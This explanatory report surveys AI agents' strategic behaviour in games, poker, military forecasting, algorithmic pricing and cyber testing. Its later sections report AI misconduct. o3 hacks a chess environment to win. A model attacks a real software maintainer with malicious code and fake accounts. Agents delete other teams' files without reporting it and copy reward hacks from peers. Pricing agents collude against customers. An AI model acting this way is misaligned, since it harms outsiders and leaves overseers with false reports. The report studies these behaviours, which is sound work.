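*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used rock-paper-scissors to show that language models can exploit opponents without being trained to do so. It compared four models with 411 people from an earlier study. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

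Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. The equilibrium strategy of choosing at random earns 0.67 points a round on average, while a player who has worked out such a rule can earn at least 2.6.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than the humans against these programs, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of a game, the humans were winning about as often as these models. The smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse than the humans, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Every group failed against the most complex of the fixed rules.

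To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used an AI system to search for short computer programs that predicted each player's choices. The best simple program for humans tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models tracked what the opponent tended to play after each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 tracked more of the history. These programs predict behaviour well, but they do not show how a person or a model reasons.

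The human participants were not expert players, and the fixed programs could not punish anyone for exploiting them. Libratus and Pluribus avoided exploiting their opponents because a real opponent can punish it. Some of the 15 programs did adapt to their opponent's habits, and win rates against those programs were generally lower. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier study found GPT-4 worse than humans at a similar, shorter game, so this result changed within a few model generations.

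### Poker between language models

Poker measures playing style more directly. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) presented a public tournament of two-player poker as a test of "risk management". TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that OpenAI's o3 won an earlier five-day contest of nine chatbots by playing most consistently, and that most of the models had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

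Researchers usually measure looseness by the share of hands in which a player chooses to put money in the pot, and aggression by the number of bets and raises per call. In *Poker Arena*, seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands.

| Model in *Poker Arena* | Hands played | Bets and raises per call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 14.8% (lowest) | Not the highest or lowest |
| GPT | 32.0% (highest) | Not the highest or lowest |
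| Claude | 28.6% | 2.46 |
| Kimi | 21–29% | 0.69 (lowest) |
| Grok | 21–29% | 3.34 (highest) |

Claude won the most chips and Grok came second, while GPT finished in the middle despite playing the most hands. *Game Arena* (2026) also found no simple link between style and profit. GPT-5.2 played 96.4% of its hands and made the most money, but GPT-5 mini played 89.6% and lost the most. Gemini 3 Pro Preview played the fewest, at 55.2%. These percentages are much higher than those in *Poker Arena*, partly because a player with only one opponent should enter far more hands. Neither set of figures includes a human baseline, so they show how models differ from each other but not whether they are looser or more aggressive than people.

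*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* found that language models could not compete with traditional poker programs, and that their actions often did not match their own reasoning. A model that explains why it should fold may then call, so its explanation doesn't reliably predict how much risk it will take. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues have since built a public benchmark that tests models against a superhuman program with a near-equilibrium strategy. This could help distinguish sound aggression from mistakes that other language models fail to exploit.

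Extra guidance may change how loosely or aggressively a model plays. *PokerSkill* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus relevant advice from a library of poker skills at each decision, and concluded that models can play at expert level without further training. It also tested the same models with only a generic instruction. Measuring looseness and aggression in both conditions would show how much of a model's style comes from the advice.

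In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker programs instead of playing the hands themselves, then ran tournaments between the programs. The leading models tended to write balanced or aggressive programs, while lower-ranked models wrote more defensive ones.

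## Predicting conduct in war, markets and computer networks, 2020 to 2026

In 2023 Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, used many of these games to judge what AI could do in war. He concluded that agents adjust their play more finely than humans do, "regulating their degree of aggressiveness or caution to what is called for", and that they are not, in general, more aggressive or more cautious.

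Suppose a human attacks in 60% of the positions where attacking is sound and in 30% of those where it is not, while an agent attacks in 90% of the sound positions and none of the others.

| Share of positions where attacking is sound | How often the human attacks | How often the agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 80% | 54% | 72% |

The same agent would look cautious in a game that rarely rewards attacks and aggressive in one that often does. Scharre's thesis is therefore consistent with both AlphaGo's quiet play when ahead and OpenAI Five's constant pressure.

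### From games to warfare

Scharre's argument about war relies mostly on StarCraft II and Dota 2. Human and AI players in these games command units with the same speed and abilities, so he attributes the agents' victories to better command and control, meaning how they process information, make decisions and act on them. Armies need command and control too. Scharre doesn't expect the games' algorithms or tactics to work in combat, but he thinks the agents' speed, precision, coordination, "calculated risk-taking, and aggression" could be extremely valuable there. He wants the US military to invest in prototypes, experiments and wargames to test this.

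Scharre also warns that these agents are brittle. Whenever Dota's developer updated the game, OpenAI's engineers had to modify the network or train a new one from scratch. In combat, an enemy can change the situation on purpose. He adds that agents often learn a mediocre strategy because it is easier to discover than a good one.

Brittleness matters for aggression because an agent learns when to attack through the same training as the rest of its play. KataGo still rated its win as almost certain while amateurs were surrounding its stones. A military agent with a similar gap in its training could attack confidently when it should retreat.

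### Weaknesses in the evidence

Scharre's examples are mostly agents that became famous by winning, and winning makes an agent's level of aggression look like what the situation required. Less successful agents fit the thesis poorly. DORA started fights in Diplomacy that good players would have avoided, and the racing drone Swift, which appeared after Scharre's article, flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind.

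Researchers testing the thesis would have to decide how much aggression a position calls for before seeing what the agent does. In chess or Go, they could use a stronger engine to sort positions by whether attacking is sound, then compare how often humans and agents attack in each group. Scharre instead quotes players and developers. Many of the players had just lost, and a losing player is likely to feel under pressure whatever the opponent's style.

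The article is also inconsistent about aggression. It lists "aggressiveness, and risk-taking" among the qualities in which agents are superior to humans, but later says that agents are not generally more aggressive. These statements are compatible only if "superior" means that agents judge better when to be aggressive. But the article also describes OpenAI Five as unusually aggressive, which suggests that Scharre sometimes meant that agents attack more often.

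The hardest problem in forecasting from games is that their rules and payoffs are fixed. A chess program can only make legal moves, however boldly it plays. In an experiment by Palisade Research, language models playing chess could also access the game's files. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that researchers told OpenAI's o3 to beat Stockfish, which it could not do by normal play. It won no games fairly, but in 88% of runs it hacked the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted such hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

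A losing player should gamble, and o3 found an option other than continuing the chess game. Studying its style in games against ordinary opponents would not have revealed that option, because the important choice was whether to keep playing chess.

### What a forecast needs

To predict how an agent will behave outside a game, a forecaster needs to know its objective, how heavily it is penalized for losing, which opponents it trained against, what kind of opponent it assumes it is facing, and what it can perceive and do. If a navy used an AI system to decide how closely its uncrewed boats should approach unidentified ships, for example, changing any one of these could change the forecast.

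| Condition | Would bring the boats closer | Would keep them further away |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reward for each ship identified | Reward for each day without an incident |
| Cost of losing | A lost boat costs nothing | A lost boat costs as much as ten identifications |
| Training opponents | Ships that always turn away | Ships that fire or call for help |
| Assumed opponent | A crew that reacts slowly | A crew as capable as the agent |
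| What the agent can perceive and do | Exact positions and precise steering | Delayed radar and slow turns |

The larger the penalty for losing a boat, the safer an approach has to look before the agent attempts it. The penalty for losing had the same effect on the dogfighting and racing agents.

Operators can also change the opponent that an agent assumes it is facing, as with KataGo's handicap mode. In the naval example, an agent trained against alert crews would still take more risks if its operators told it to expect slow ones. A prompt can change several conditions at once for a language model. In the crisis simulations, a few sentences changed both the model's goal and the danger it appeared to face.

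The forecast also depends on how two such agents interact. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre asked whether armed forces could have a "flash war" that escalates like a flash crash in financial markets, where trading programs react to each other faster than people can intervene. Two boats that each approach cautiously when alone might still escalate if each treats the other's approach as a threat. Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn to hold back, and the best evidence for this comes from pricing.

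### Algorithms that learned not to undercut

In a market, the closest thing to an attack is cutting prices to take a rival's customers. The conditions above suggest that pricing agents will be less aggressive than OpenAI Five and won't wage constant price wars. A firm's objective is usually its own profit, which doesn't require the rival to lose, and a rival that can see a price cut can respond to it.

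Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with two simulated firms. Each used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error, to choose among 15 prices. The algorithm kept a table with a value, Q, for charging each price after each combination of the two firms' last prices. After every period it updated one entry:

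new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (profit now + δ · best Q in the next period)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and δ sets how much the algorithm values future profit. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on the table. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Both algorithms learned to charge high prices. On a scale where 0% is the profit at competitive prices and 100% is the profit of a monopolist that controls both firms, their profits ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning and experimentation settings. When one firm cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, then both gradually returned to their earlier prices.

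The demand formula in the experiment shows why restraint is profitable. If each firm earns 100 per period at competitive prices, each earns about 151 at the monopoly price, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns about 185. Undercutting gains the firm about 34 once. If the rival responds with competitive prices from then on, the firm loses about 51 in every later period. With the experiment's discount factor (δ) of 0.95, those losses add up to about 29 times the gain. The punishments in the experiment were temporary, so the actual ratio was smaller.

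Undercutting would pay in the same calculation if δ fell below about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues found that the algorithms' extra profit dropped from over 80% of the possible gain to 16% when they lowered δ to 0.35. Much of that 16% could come from the limited choice of prices. Algorithms that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a cut, also priced almost competitively. The learning method was the same in each case, so the algorithms' restraint depended on δ and on their memory of past prices.

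These algorithms learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle at typical settings. That is about 19 months at one price change a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. A firm would probably not wait that long while its software experimented with random prices.

There is some evidence of the same effect in real markets. In a 2024 paper, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software had become widely available in 2017. Profit margins rose when stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without rivals. The researchers had to infer when each station adopted the software from changes in its pricing,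 so the evidence is less direct than evidence from a simulation.

### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a similar market for 300 periods. The researchers told each copy to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that the rival was also a program.

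The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version repeated that profit was the goal. The other encouraged the model to try "possibly risky or aggressive options" and added that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level in both versions, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, models given the first version also answered that undercutting sells more, so missing information did not cause the difference.

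Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written plans affected their prices. They returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The model then set substantially higher prices. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer model.

Skilled humans may behave similarly. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Managers with weaker skills undercut their competitors more often, got into more price wars and earned less. The models did not compete against these managers, so the studies cannot show which group was less aggressive. But they suggest that restraint in pricing can come from skill, not only from being a machine.

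The models' restraint in price competition is easy to disrupt. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two similar, patient agents kept prices high, but pairing different agents weakened the effect. Patient agents using a recent closed-source model raised prices by 57%, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1, but their prices also fell further than DeepSeek-R1's when the agents prioritized immediate profit. When agents were instructed to avoid collusion, prices fell below the competitive equilibrium, almost to cost. The previously less aggressive model then competed more aggressively than its own profit justified.

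A pricing agent that avoids conflict with its rival can still harm customers. Someone who measured only aggression between firms would miss this.

### An attack on a real software project

Computer networks are a harder test because actions in a game can reach real systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models could do in a cyberattack. In July 2026 it gave several models a "capture the flag" challenge, in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had access to the real internet, and some safeguards were off. AISI's security team then noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

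Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says in its October account that the attack caused no real-world harm.

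Several of the conditions for a forecast pointed towards this result. The objective was to obtain the data, the model could reach outside the simulated network, and it faced nothing comparable to the prosecution a human tester would risk if caught. It also described the people it targeted as simulated. But this explanation was made after the event, and in most runs under the same conditions the model did not take such actions.

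Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the model attacked because it honestly mistook the maintainer, a real person, for part of the test. They restarted the task from a point shortly before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added information to the model's summary of its earlier work, such as signs that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue in some runs and asked it about the maintainer in others.

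After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but even after 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its answers were therefore a very poor predictor of its conduct. Several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between answers and conduct, although its size depended on how the researchers worded the question.

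Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid reasons only for the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training to complete tasks encouraged it, but they could not check this without details of the training.

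### The same rate can support different forecasts

Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 simulated challenges where attacking an outsider might help. The models began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
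| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier or it had better tools. Such obstacles are shrinking for newer models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with safeguards off, solved a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness.

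Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more reassuring. However, the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to raise the possibility that researchers were testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. These results don't show whether the newer models have better judgment or behave better when they think they are being tested.

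GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought no real person was involved. The attack still went beyond its instructions. The rates also don't show whether any model was more aggressive than a human, because no human security testers attempted the same challenges.

### Cheating rates

An agent can break the limits of a task without attacking anyone. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This bears directly on forecasts based on games, because it tests whether agents stay within limits that a game would enforce automatically.

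The test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
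| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the test cannot reliably rank models with similar scores. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to come from chance, so no single forecast applies to AI agents in general. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

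Greater ability does not seem to explain the differences. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, and CyberScoop reports that the rate was unrelated to a model's capability. The researchers suspected training methods instead. A low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs but attacked outsiders in only 1% of AISI's simulated challenges.

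An agent's behaviour can also change when it sees what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the checker had accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tested one agent alone and then deployed hundreds that could read each other's work might therefore see far more cheating than it did in testing.
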